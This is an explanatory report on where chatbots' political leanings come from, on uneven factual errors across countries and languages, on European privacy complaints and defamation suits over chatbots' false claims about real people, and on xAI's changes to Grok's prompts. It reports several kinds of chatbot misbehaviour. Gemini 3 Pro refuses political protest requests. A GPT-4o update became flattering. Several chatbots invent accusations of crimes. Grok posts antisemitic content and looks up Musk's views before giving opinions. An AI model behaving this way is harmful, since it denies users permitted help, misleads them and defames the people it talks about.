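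The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the scripted news adds to it. The effect was strongest in Chinese and also appeared, more weakly, in English. The model was trained on the scripted news last, and models tend to retain recent text better, so the same articles scattered through trillions of tokens might have a smaller effect.

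Two further studies tested commercial models for the same pattern by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing the language of each prompt. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With a language model as the judge, the figure for China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions from real users.

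The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers about its government tended to be in its own language, compared with English. This evidence is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much text their people put online and how foreign journalists write about them. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. The pattern remained when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, and it was specific to questions about the country itself. But they did not retrain a model on state media from any of the 37 countries, so the causal evidence comes only from China.

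Because the original models were at least two years old by publication, the researchers repeated several tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on their companion website, covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. All nine answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* finds the same relationship with press freedom as the original paper. Unlike that paper, the new tests leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the cross-national questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the results cover fewer of the questions for some models than for others.

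The gap between a model's Chinese and English answers is a poor measure of how much it favours China. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap was small, with the Chinese answer more favourable in 59% of comparisons, because its English answers about China were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models with each other in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

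Newer models also complete more of the state-media phrases from memory, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Part of this increase may come from a change in the test, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commentary.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) also supports the view that base models already have leanings. The study compared the stances of documents in open training datasets with those of models trained on them, across eight policy issues such as migration and social welfare. It found a strong correlation (r = 0.88), which was present in most base models before any post-training. However, the study covered only a few issues. The datasets also took very similar positions, so the result cannot show how a model would change if its developer chose different text.

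*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to testing cause, though it studies cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment) rather than political views. The researchers fine-tuned different base models on each other's instruction datasets, and the models largely kept the biases from their own pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) similarly reports that post-training only modestly changed the strength of stereotypes in three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

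### How both can hold

The two 2026 studies varied different stages of training. In the Llama 2 experiment, Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text and kept the post-training the same. Bladon and Bent compared models with the same pretraining before and after post-training. Both teams found that the stage they varied can change a model's answers. Neither measured how much of a commercial model's perspective comes from each stage, so the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* claims more than the paper's results support.

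The two studies also asked about different subjects. Waight and colleagues asked about leaders, institutions and political systems, which Chinese state media cover constantly. Bladon and Bent asked about symmetrical incidents that could involve any two countries, which excluded Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. A model could learn from newspapers to describe China's political system as democratic without learning whom to blame when China and Canada dispute a flight path. Post-training might then affect whom the model blames much more than how it describes the political system.

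Post-training may also bring out a leaning that came from pretraining. Waight and colleagues had to fine-tune their Llama 2 versions on English instructions before the models could answer questions. Every version received the same instructions, so these cannot explain why the versions gave different answers about China and only revealed a difference from pretraining. Alibaba's post-training may have done something similar to Qwen, whose pretraining data Bladon and Bent describe as mainly Chinese. Applying another developer's post-training to Qwen's base model, and Alibaba's post-training to another developer's base model, would help settle this.

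Bladon and Bent's own data hint that pretraining matters. Before post-training, all seven base models were already more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81 in log-odds. Most of these shifts are small, and Mistral's is unreliable for the reason given above, but they go in the direction Waight and colleagues would predict. After post-training, five of the seven models showed such a shift. The average shift was not significantly larger than in the base models (p = 0.66), so the study does not establish that post-training strengthens the effect of Chinese prompts.

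### What a forced choice measures

Researchers have often studied model opinions by giving models surveys written for people. OpinionQA, for example, contains multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, along with the answers of different groups. Researchers can ask a model these questions and see which group's answers are most like the model's. This method takes few resources and lets researchers compare models with people, which most other tests don't.

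Models' answers can depend on the format of the question. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), all six models chose substantially different options when researchers changed the order of the options in multiple-choice tasks. Rewording the prompt mattered much less, and no order made the models' choices resemble people's. The answers could therefore support the conclusion that the models differed from people, but not a precise estimate of what the models preferred.

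*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) gave models the World Values Survey in three languages. The results changed significantly depending on whether the model reasoned before answering, and on whether the study used its most likely answer or sampled many. These choices could make a study overstate or understate how closely a model's values match a population's. Even a high average match can mislead, because a person's answers to different questions are related, and a model's may not be related in the same way.

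Multiple-choice questions may also fail to measure what a model would write freely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites evidence that models often pick the "least-wrong" option by elimination, and argues that multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question probably measure different things. Researchers disagree about which way this distorts the results. *GYROval* (2026) lists three studies with different findings. In one, models' survey answers looked close to random after corrections for the order and labels of the options. Another found stronger cultural alignment without fixed options, and the third found the two formats relatively consistent.

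Bladon and Bent also asked the post-trained models to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Six of the seven leaned the same way as before, but the strength of the leaning changed a great deal. Qwen's log-odds fell from +2.91, or about 18 to 1, to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. The answer letters it wrote were split almost evenly between China and the other country, so someone reading them would see much less of a leaning than the 18-to-1 odds suggest. GLM went from -0.10 to -2.47, or about 12 to 1 against China, which is odd for a model supposedly shifted towards its developer's side.

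The format probably doesn't fully explain the effect of post-training, though. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, put real people's survey answers into the prompt as examples. This made the results more stable. It also made the comparison between base and post-trained models fairer, because the examples show a base model what kind of answer to give. They still found that post-training can change the direction of a model's political bias.

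Buyl and colleagues, like Waight and colleagues, avoid much of this problem by letting models write freely. But a person or model then has to judge whether each text is favourable, which introduces the judge's own leanings. Waight and colleagues compared their automated judges with human judges and found similar results.

### Who could change a model's leaning

The study of political figures does not identify a cause, so it can't show who could remove that cause. Its results do suggest that users can ask another model or ask in another language. Buyl and colleagues do not want developers or governments to enforce neutrality, because people from different cultures would define it differently. They would prefer regulators to require openness about design choices and to prevent monopolies. A choice of models helps people who know that models differ and have a good alternative in their language,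 but it doesn't change the model that everyone else uses.

If a leaning comes from post-training, the developer can change it without pretraining a new model, and so can anyone who downloads the base version. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in different proportions. When most of the examples came from one group, the models sided with that group even more often than its share of the examples, on questions that the training covered.

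They then tried to undo the leanings in eleven versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. A second round of training on example answers with a roughly even mix of opinions returned every version to about equal agreement with both groups, even those that had sided almost entirely with one. Another common method, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left the versions close to where they had started when the mix was even. The most extreme versions needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing group to undo their leanings.

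Liu and colleagues used fewer than 5,000 training examples for each pair of groups, so a university or a newspaper with access to the weights could do this work. However, if later training had reversed a model's leaning, the model was easier to push into different answers afterwards.

A prompt is easier to change, but it may leave some of the leaning in place. Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. When asked which country acted more justifiably, its odds for China fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1 (log-odds of +3.09 and +1.37). Any user or business building on the model could add the same instruction.

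If the leaning comes from pretraining text, the developer has the most direct control, because it decides what to collect and what to remove. Removing state-coordinated material would still be difficult. Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of it. The developer could instead search for the copied passages, as the researchers did, but would first need a collection of the originals. It could also make its model answer the same way in every language, for instance by translating questions internally, but this would hide the difference between Chinese and English without removing the influence.

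Publishers and governments also affect what text models are trained on. State media are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or block the programs that collect training data. A newspaper that opens its archive gives developers more text to balance the state's version, but it gives up income or control and can't make developers use the archive. A government that wants to influence models gives up less by making its media free. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to pursue it deliberately.

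Outsiders can train an open-weight model further to change the effects of its pretraining text. Waight and colleagues chose Llama 2 13B partly because it fits on a single high-end chip, and training it on 6,400 articles was enough to change its answers. Independent journalism might shift a model in the other direction with as little hardware and text, though they did not test that.

Some political behaviour is much easier to attribute to the developer. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models with identical requests for political criticism of governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of those about freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article on AI models and Chinese censorship, reports that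 Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Cambodia's king, and that it often cited local law when it refused such requests. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the political requests about any country. Training on web text evidently doesn't make a model refuse these requests, and Google could change how Gemini 3 Pro handles them without waiting for the text online to change.

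## Whose factual errors are found and fixed?

Factual errors should be easier to correct than political leanings, because no developer wants its model to get a birth date or a court case wrong. But models make more errors about some countries and in some languages than others, and developers can target only the errors they know about. Several people and companies that chatbots have falsely linked to crimes or fraud also say the errors continued after they told the developer.

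### Errors by country

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models for 11 statistics about each country, such as its population, and compared the answers with World Bank data. Error rates were about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. All of those models are now out of date.

*ListQA* (2026) found that newer models still do worst on questions about Africa and Asia and best on those about the Americas and Europe. The gap appeared in every model family and size. The paper used a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) in which each answer is a list, and grouped the questions by the continent their Wikipedia source material came from. The researchers suspect that training text contains too few facts about Africa and Asia.

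The gap can also favor Africa. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the model Velvet-14B scored 66% on 341 questions about Africa and 59% on 4,288 about Europe. The 95% confidence intervals (61–71% and 58–60%) do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The questions about Africa may have been easier, though. Any test that asks different questions about each continent has this problem, including *ListQA*. *WorldBench* avoided it by asking for the same statistics everywhere.

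Some of the largest gaps are in history. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tested five models on historical events in 11 scenarios, such as checking a fact, writing a social media post or preparing a debate argument. It rated 38% of the responses about Guinea non-factual, against 18% for China, 16% for Japan and 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union. Each of these figures is based on at least 50 events and 2,750 responses. Many other countries' figures are based on only a few events. Iran's 53% comes from a single event, so it means very little.

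Missing knowledge may not explain all of these errors. Every model had a low error rate when asked to check facts, but error rates for debate arguments and social media posts varied widely between models. A model that can state the facts correctly may still write something false because the task seems to call for it.

Models know some countries better than others, even when those countries share a language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models with yes-or-no questions about local expressions. Eight of them scored highest on Spain, although Mexico has more than twice as many inhabitants. On average, the models scored lowest on Equatorial Guinea and Chile. Chile is fairly rich and well connected, so a lack of online text probably doesn't explain its low score. The test covered local expressions, so its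 results may not apply to knowledge of a country's laws or history.

Some models decline to answer instead of getting the answer wrong. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, was more likely to decline questions about sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the island states of Oceania. The model made a factual claim in response to only 11.4% of all queries, and the audit did not check whether those claims were true. A refusal is better than a false statement, but it leaves the user with no specific error to report.

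### Errors by language

A hallucination is something a model makes up and presents as fact. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) measured how often five models hallucinated in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, hallucinated in up to 60% of its answers, most often in Icelandic. Larger models generally hallucinated less, but rates were still higher in the languages with less text, particularly Icelandic. The researchers counted hallucinations with classifiers they had trained on artificially created errors. If those classifiers work less well in Icelandic, part of the gap could be measurement error.

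*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested models on facts about nine countries, including the birth years of leaders and the locations of monuments. On leaders, every model did significantly worse in non-Western languages. On monuments, only GPT-4 performed fairly evenly across Western languages, Japanese and Hindi. If a model can locate a monument when asked in English but not in Hindi, its training text must have contained the location, so better training in Hindi may help more than adding text about the monument.

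Newer and larger models probably make fewer errors about almost every country. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears in the training text. But a larger model can recall more about Guinea than a smaller one does and still recall much less about Guinea than about France. *ListQA* found such a gap even in the largest models it tested. It is harder to tell whether the gap has narrowed, because these studies use different questions and several tested small or old models. To find out, researchers would need to ask successive generations of leading models the same questions about each country.

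### What the tests leave out

Developers use benchmarks to find weaknesses and to choose between versions of a model. *Global MMLU* (Singh et al., 2024) audited MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers used for years as a headline measure of ability. It found that 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe, and translating the exam into a language such as Swahili doesn't change that.

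The mix of questions also affects which improvements look worthwhile. If the overall score is an average over all questions, then

gain in overall score = share of the questions × gain on those questions

In *ListQA*, 78% of the questions are about North America. Improving a model by 10 points on those questions would raise its overall score by 7.8 points, while the same improvement on questions about all the other continents would raise it by only 2.2. A team that judges its work by the overall score will focus on North America, even if users elsewhere need the improvement more. *ListQA* acknowledges this imbalance and calls for rebalancing the questions.

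A developer can learn about a model's weaknesses without a benchmark, for example from users' conversations, and general improvements can help with subjects that no benchmark covers. But a developer that doesn't test a subject may not notice when a new version gets worse at it. *Place Matters* (2025) proposes a method for comparing how often models hallucinate about the law in different places. A developer could use it to find out whether its model gives people in Auckland worse legal information than people in Los Angeles.

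Some widely spoken languages have so little online text that they are hard to test. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the sites that developers use for training data, according to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025). Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has far more online text than its population would suggest, but it still had the worst results of the four languages that Thoresen and Smart tested. They did not test Javanese, so the largest gaps between languages are probably wider than the measured ones.

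Khanna and Li compared the offline strength of 7,613 languages (how many people speak them and whether children still learn them) with their presence on the web, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and language archives. About 2,000 were above the median offline and below it online. The researchers overstate this result by describing these as languages with millions of speakers. Only a few hundred languages have even one million, so most of the 2,000 must be much smaller than Javanese.

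Automatic checks are also weaker in some languages. *Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect hallucinations in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. The models did best in English and worst in Hindi, one of the most widely spoken languages in the world. A developer that uses one model to check another will therefore miss more errors in Hindi than in English.

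### How users report an error

A thumbs-down button helps only if the user realises the answer is wrong, and people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Developers also have outside experts test models before release, but the developers usually pick the experts and the subjects, so the testing finds errors mainly where they already expect them.

A person who finds a false statement about themselves can contact OpenAI through a privacy website or by email. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Austria CSO files privacy complaint over ChatGPT misinformation* quotes the company's warning that "we may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance". If a correction fails, they can use another form to ask the company to keep their information out of ChatGPT's answers.

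There seem to be no public figures on who uses these channels, in which languages, or how many reports lead to a correction. Languages with few users probably produce few reports, but that is a guess. Developers sometimes use ratings in training. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal for a GPT-4o update, and that they might have helped make the model too flattering. A developer can't tell from a thumbs-down which sentence was wrong or what the right answer is.

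### The right to accurate data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate (Article 5) and gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (Article 16). If a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, it can comply by changing the date in the customer's record. Every later lookup then returns the new date.

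A language model has no separate record for each person that can be corrected. Training on text about a person slightly changes many weights, which also help produce text about other people and subjects. If someone's true date of birth appeared rarely or never in the training data, a wrong date can be the most likely continuation, and the model outputs it as fact. Fine-tuning the model on the right date may not correct its answers to differently phrased questions, and it may change its answers about other people.

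The Austrian privacy group noyb tested these rights in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was not possible. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), the company could block prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. That would remove true information about a public figure along with the false date, and it could also affect anyone else with the same name.

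Removing a person from the training data is also difficult. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes another case, in which a complainant in the Netherlands wanted a copy of his data from OpenAI and objected to its use in training. OpenAI explained that it had no index of its training data by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and did not find his, but this could not reveal every mention of him. It promised to filter his verified data out of future training runs, which does not change existing models.

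Filtering may not stop a model from inventing things either. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) point out that a hallucination is new content and doesn't reproduce an error in the training data. They also ask whether a made-up statement about a real person counts as personal data, and suggest that this depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. If it isn't personal data, the right to rectification doesn't apply.

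The next noyb complaint concerned a false statement that looked factual. When a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). The answer also included details that resembled his real life. In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model.

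By then, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. The model might still repeat the story when it answers without searching, and an outsider cannot inspect a closed model's weights to find out.

Neither complaint had led to a published decision at last report. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, which made Ireland's Data Protection Commission its lead regulator for complaints across the EU, according to Mondaq's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*. The Austrian regulator decided in September 2024 that the birth-date complaint was not its responsibility alone. Ireland's complaint-handling unit took up that complaint in January 2025, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending late that year. The Holmen complaint was with the Irish regulator in October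 2026, 19 months after noyb filed it.

Other European authorities have not forced a correction either. In 2024, a task force of the EU's data protection authorities concluded that OpenAI's measures to inform users about ChatGPT were useful but did not satisfy the accuracy principle, according to PYMNTS's *European Data Protection Authorities to Investigate OpenAI's ChatGPT*. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million that year for several GDPR violations. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of the regulator's work on AI. Its headings include transparency, children and the right to object, but not accuracy.

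### Defamation suits

In the United States, people have sued for defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. The summary falsely said that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025).

OpenAI won the case in May 2025. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) gives two grounds for the ruling. Given the circumstances and ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact. Walters, as a public figure, also had to prove "actual malice" and could not. He would have had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The warnings helped OpenAI win but did not make ChatGPT's answers more accurate.

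Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, got further with Meta. He sued in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A Meta executive apologised publicly and acknowledged that the company's first fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. They settled in August, and Meta made Starbuck an adviser on political bias in its AI. The role gave him some influence over the perspectives the AI expresses, which hardly any other user has.

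Starbuck then sued Google, and his complaint describes a long series of reports. In December 2023, he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard, later merged into Gemini, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received notices from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over, which include false accusations of sexual assault, date from 14 August or later.

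These are allegations, and Google disputes liability. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned Bard errors "that we addressed in 2023". But all 22 statements date from August to October 2025. If Starbuck's account is right, correcting Bard did not prevent its successor from generating new false accusations.

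In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the defamation case *Starbuck v. Google LLC* to continue (Adams, 2026). She assumed that the allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, and asked only whether Starbuck could possibly prove his case. She accepted for now a Google chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure the chatbot may have invented. She did not decide whether a chatbot's answer can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can.

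The Delaware case could give developers more legal reason to act on error reports. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Starbuck says he warned Google before it produced any of the 22 statements, and Adams notes that a refusal to retract can be evidence of malice. If Starbuck wins on that ground, ignoring a specific error report will expose a developer to a legal risk that it doesn't face for unreported errors.

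Several other suits concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, overviews included the false claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar company, and none of the cited sources supported it. The company says it lost contracts, including one worth $150,000, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. The same article reports that Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian musician, says an overview confused him with a sex offender who shared his surname. He learned of the error after a First Nation cancelled his concert.

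Two publishers in Munich have done better so far. Google's overviews linked them to subscription traps and fraud, partly by mixing them up with other companies. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter early in 2026, but Google did not correct the overviews, ASIS International reports. In June, a court issued a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop spreading the claims, and Google said it would appeal. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument because the overview was Google's own statement and did not indicate that it might be unreliable (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). A similar argument about warnings had helped OpenAI in Georgia.

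| Complaint | What the developer did | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date (OpenAI) | Refused to correct it; said it could only block everything about him | Pending in Ireland, late 2025 |
| Holmen (OpenAI) | Added web search to ChatGPT's answers about people | Pending in Ireland, October 2026 |
| Walters (OpenAI) | Relied partly on its warnings to users | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Starbuck (Meta) | Apologised, settled and made him an adviser | Ended, August 2025 |
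| Starbuck (Google) | Says it addressed Bard's errors in 2023 | Going ahead, July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric (Google) | Says it acted quickly to fix the problem once it found out | Back in state court, January 2026 |
| MacIsaac (Google) | No correction on public record | Filed in Ontario, February 2026 |
| Munich publishers (Google) | Did not correct the claims after their letter | Temporary injunction, June 2026 |

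There is no public record of a developer retraining a model to remove the false statement in any of these cases. Google may not need to retrain a model to fix AI Overviews, because it could stop showing a summary for a company's name, or change how the system processes its sources, without changing the weights.

### Does concentration slow repairs?

The studies show unequal error rates, but it is much harder to show that the concentration of most training capacity in a few firms makes errors about Guinea or in Icelandic last longer. No public study seems to measure how long developers take to fix reported errors, or compare those times across countries, languages or sizes of developer.

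The inference is still reasonable. Only Google can change its overviews, so the Munich publishers had to write to Google and then go to court. A firm with hundreds of millions of users loses little when a few people in a small market stop using its product. But Google had plenty of computing power when it received the letter, so its control over the product and its reasons to act seem to have mattered more in that case than its share of the world's chips.

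Scarce text is another possible cause, and it would affect small developers as much as large ones. *ListQA* found lower scores for Africa and Asia in every model family, which suggests a shared cause, such as the developers' use of text from the web. Developers' choices also matter. The small Japanese model Sarashina2.2 contained more knowledge of Japanese culture than a much larger Chinese model because its developer had used more Japanese text.

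Developers may also put less work into languages with fewer paying users. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites figures showing that Bengali, the world's seventh most spoken language, was not among the 50 languages into which companies most often adapted their products in 2020. The figures predate ChatGPT and don't show why Bengali was left out. If the reason was money, a market with many competing developers might also neglect it.

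Concentration can even speed up corrections. When Google corrects an overview, everyone who searches for that company gets the new version. If 50 developers each ran a popular search assistant, the publishers might have had to send a letter to each one.

The court cases are a poor guide to how quickly developers usually act. Starbuck has a large following, and by his account Google contacted him within a day. Holmen had noyb's lawyers. People without a large following or lawyers rarely appear in the public record, so nobody knows how many of them reported an error or what happened next. An outsider could measure how quickly developers act by reporting similar errors about different countries, in several languages, to large and small developers, and then asking their models the same questions every week.

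## What happens when a developer decides its model's answers are wrong?

On 17 June 2025, Elon Musk complained about an answer from Grok, the chatbot of his own company, xAI, and within 19 days Grok had new instructions. Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the two Munich publishers had no say in the companies they complained to.

xAI's Grok is the best documented case of a developer changing its model's political answers. Elon Musk uses X, the social network he owns, to dispute individual answers. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, and journalists and researchers have tested several versions of the model.

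### Grok in 2025

xAI launched Grok in November 2023, and Musk promotes it as an alternative to chatbots that he considers left-leaning. Users of X can tag it in a post and get a public reply. In February 2025, some of them asked who spread the most misinformation and discovered an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. As Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

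On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and restored the earlier version, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company also promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. If xAI's explanations are right, a single employee was able to change what Grok told the public each time.

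A user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly, The Independent reported. In June, Musk called this answer "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and wrote that he was working on it.

Part of Grok's answer had good support, though Musk treated all of it as an error. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that several studies have found right-wing violence in the United States tends to be more deadly. Which side commits more violent acts depends more on what researchers count, and Grok's answer included a caveat that definitions vary, as Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to Fix Grok* shows.

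Four days later, he asked X users to post facts that were politically incorrect but true, for training Grok. The replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. There is no public record of which replies, if any, xAI used.

xAI changed Grok's system prompt first. In early July, the company told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. The previous prompt had only warned against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

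On 8 July, Grok posted that people with Jewish surnames repeatedly appeared in "anti-white" activism. It recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with them and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline that day.

xAI attributed Grok's behavior to a code update, although many people blamed the new prompt. The update, made late on 7 July, accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of the instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", Storyboard18 reports in *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The update also made Grok draw on existing posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI says it found the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions. Outsiders could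 not repeat those experiments, so they cannot tell how much the published prompt contributed.

An update right after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers well to the left, and xAI soon reversed it, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. On 11 July, xAI instructed Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly. On 15 July, it brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

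When users asked xAI's new model, Grok 4, for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it often searched X for Elon Musk's views before answering. Nothing in the published prompt told it to. According to Willison (2025), xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked up what Musk or the company thought. The habit had come from training, but a change to the prompt could discourage it within days. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and promised to fix the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

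### What the prompts changed

The New York Times measured the effect of xAI's system prompts on Grok's answers. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On 8 July, Grok described the number of genders as "potentially infinite". By 11 July, it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and answering that there were two.

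By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData. xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without these prompts. This version, which the Times called "Unprompted Grok", gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

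The comparison with the business version is good evidence that the prompts caused the rightward shift. xAI could move many political answers in days and at almost no cost. But the answers on abortion moved left, which probably nobody at xAI wanted. An instruction to distrust the media does not include a position on abortion, so the model's position presumably comes from its training. To control each answer, xAI would have to write a separate instruction for every subject or change the weights.

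The replayed prompts also left out the surrounding posts on X and the old instructions that xAI blamed for the events of 8 July, so the test provides little evidence about what caused the antisemitic posts. The results may also depend on the survey format of the questions, as other research on models' survey answers has found.

Some independent evidence supports the finding that Grok changed. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. Their paper, *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, reports that the chatbots had not changed much in response to the new politics in Washington, with Grok the one noticeable exception.

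### Which way Grok leans now

"Neutral" meant only that the business version resembled its competitors, which Americans tend to see as left-leaning. In a Stanford study, more than 10,000 people in the United States rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business. Participants rated Grok the most left-wing of all, one of the researchers writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, which covers models released by late summer 2025.

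Musk kept trying to change Grok's answers, and in March 2026 he and xAI promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" model, according to *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026).

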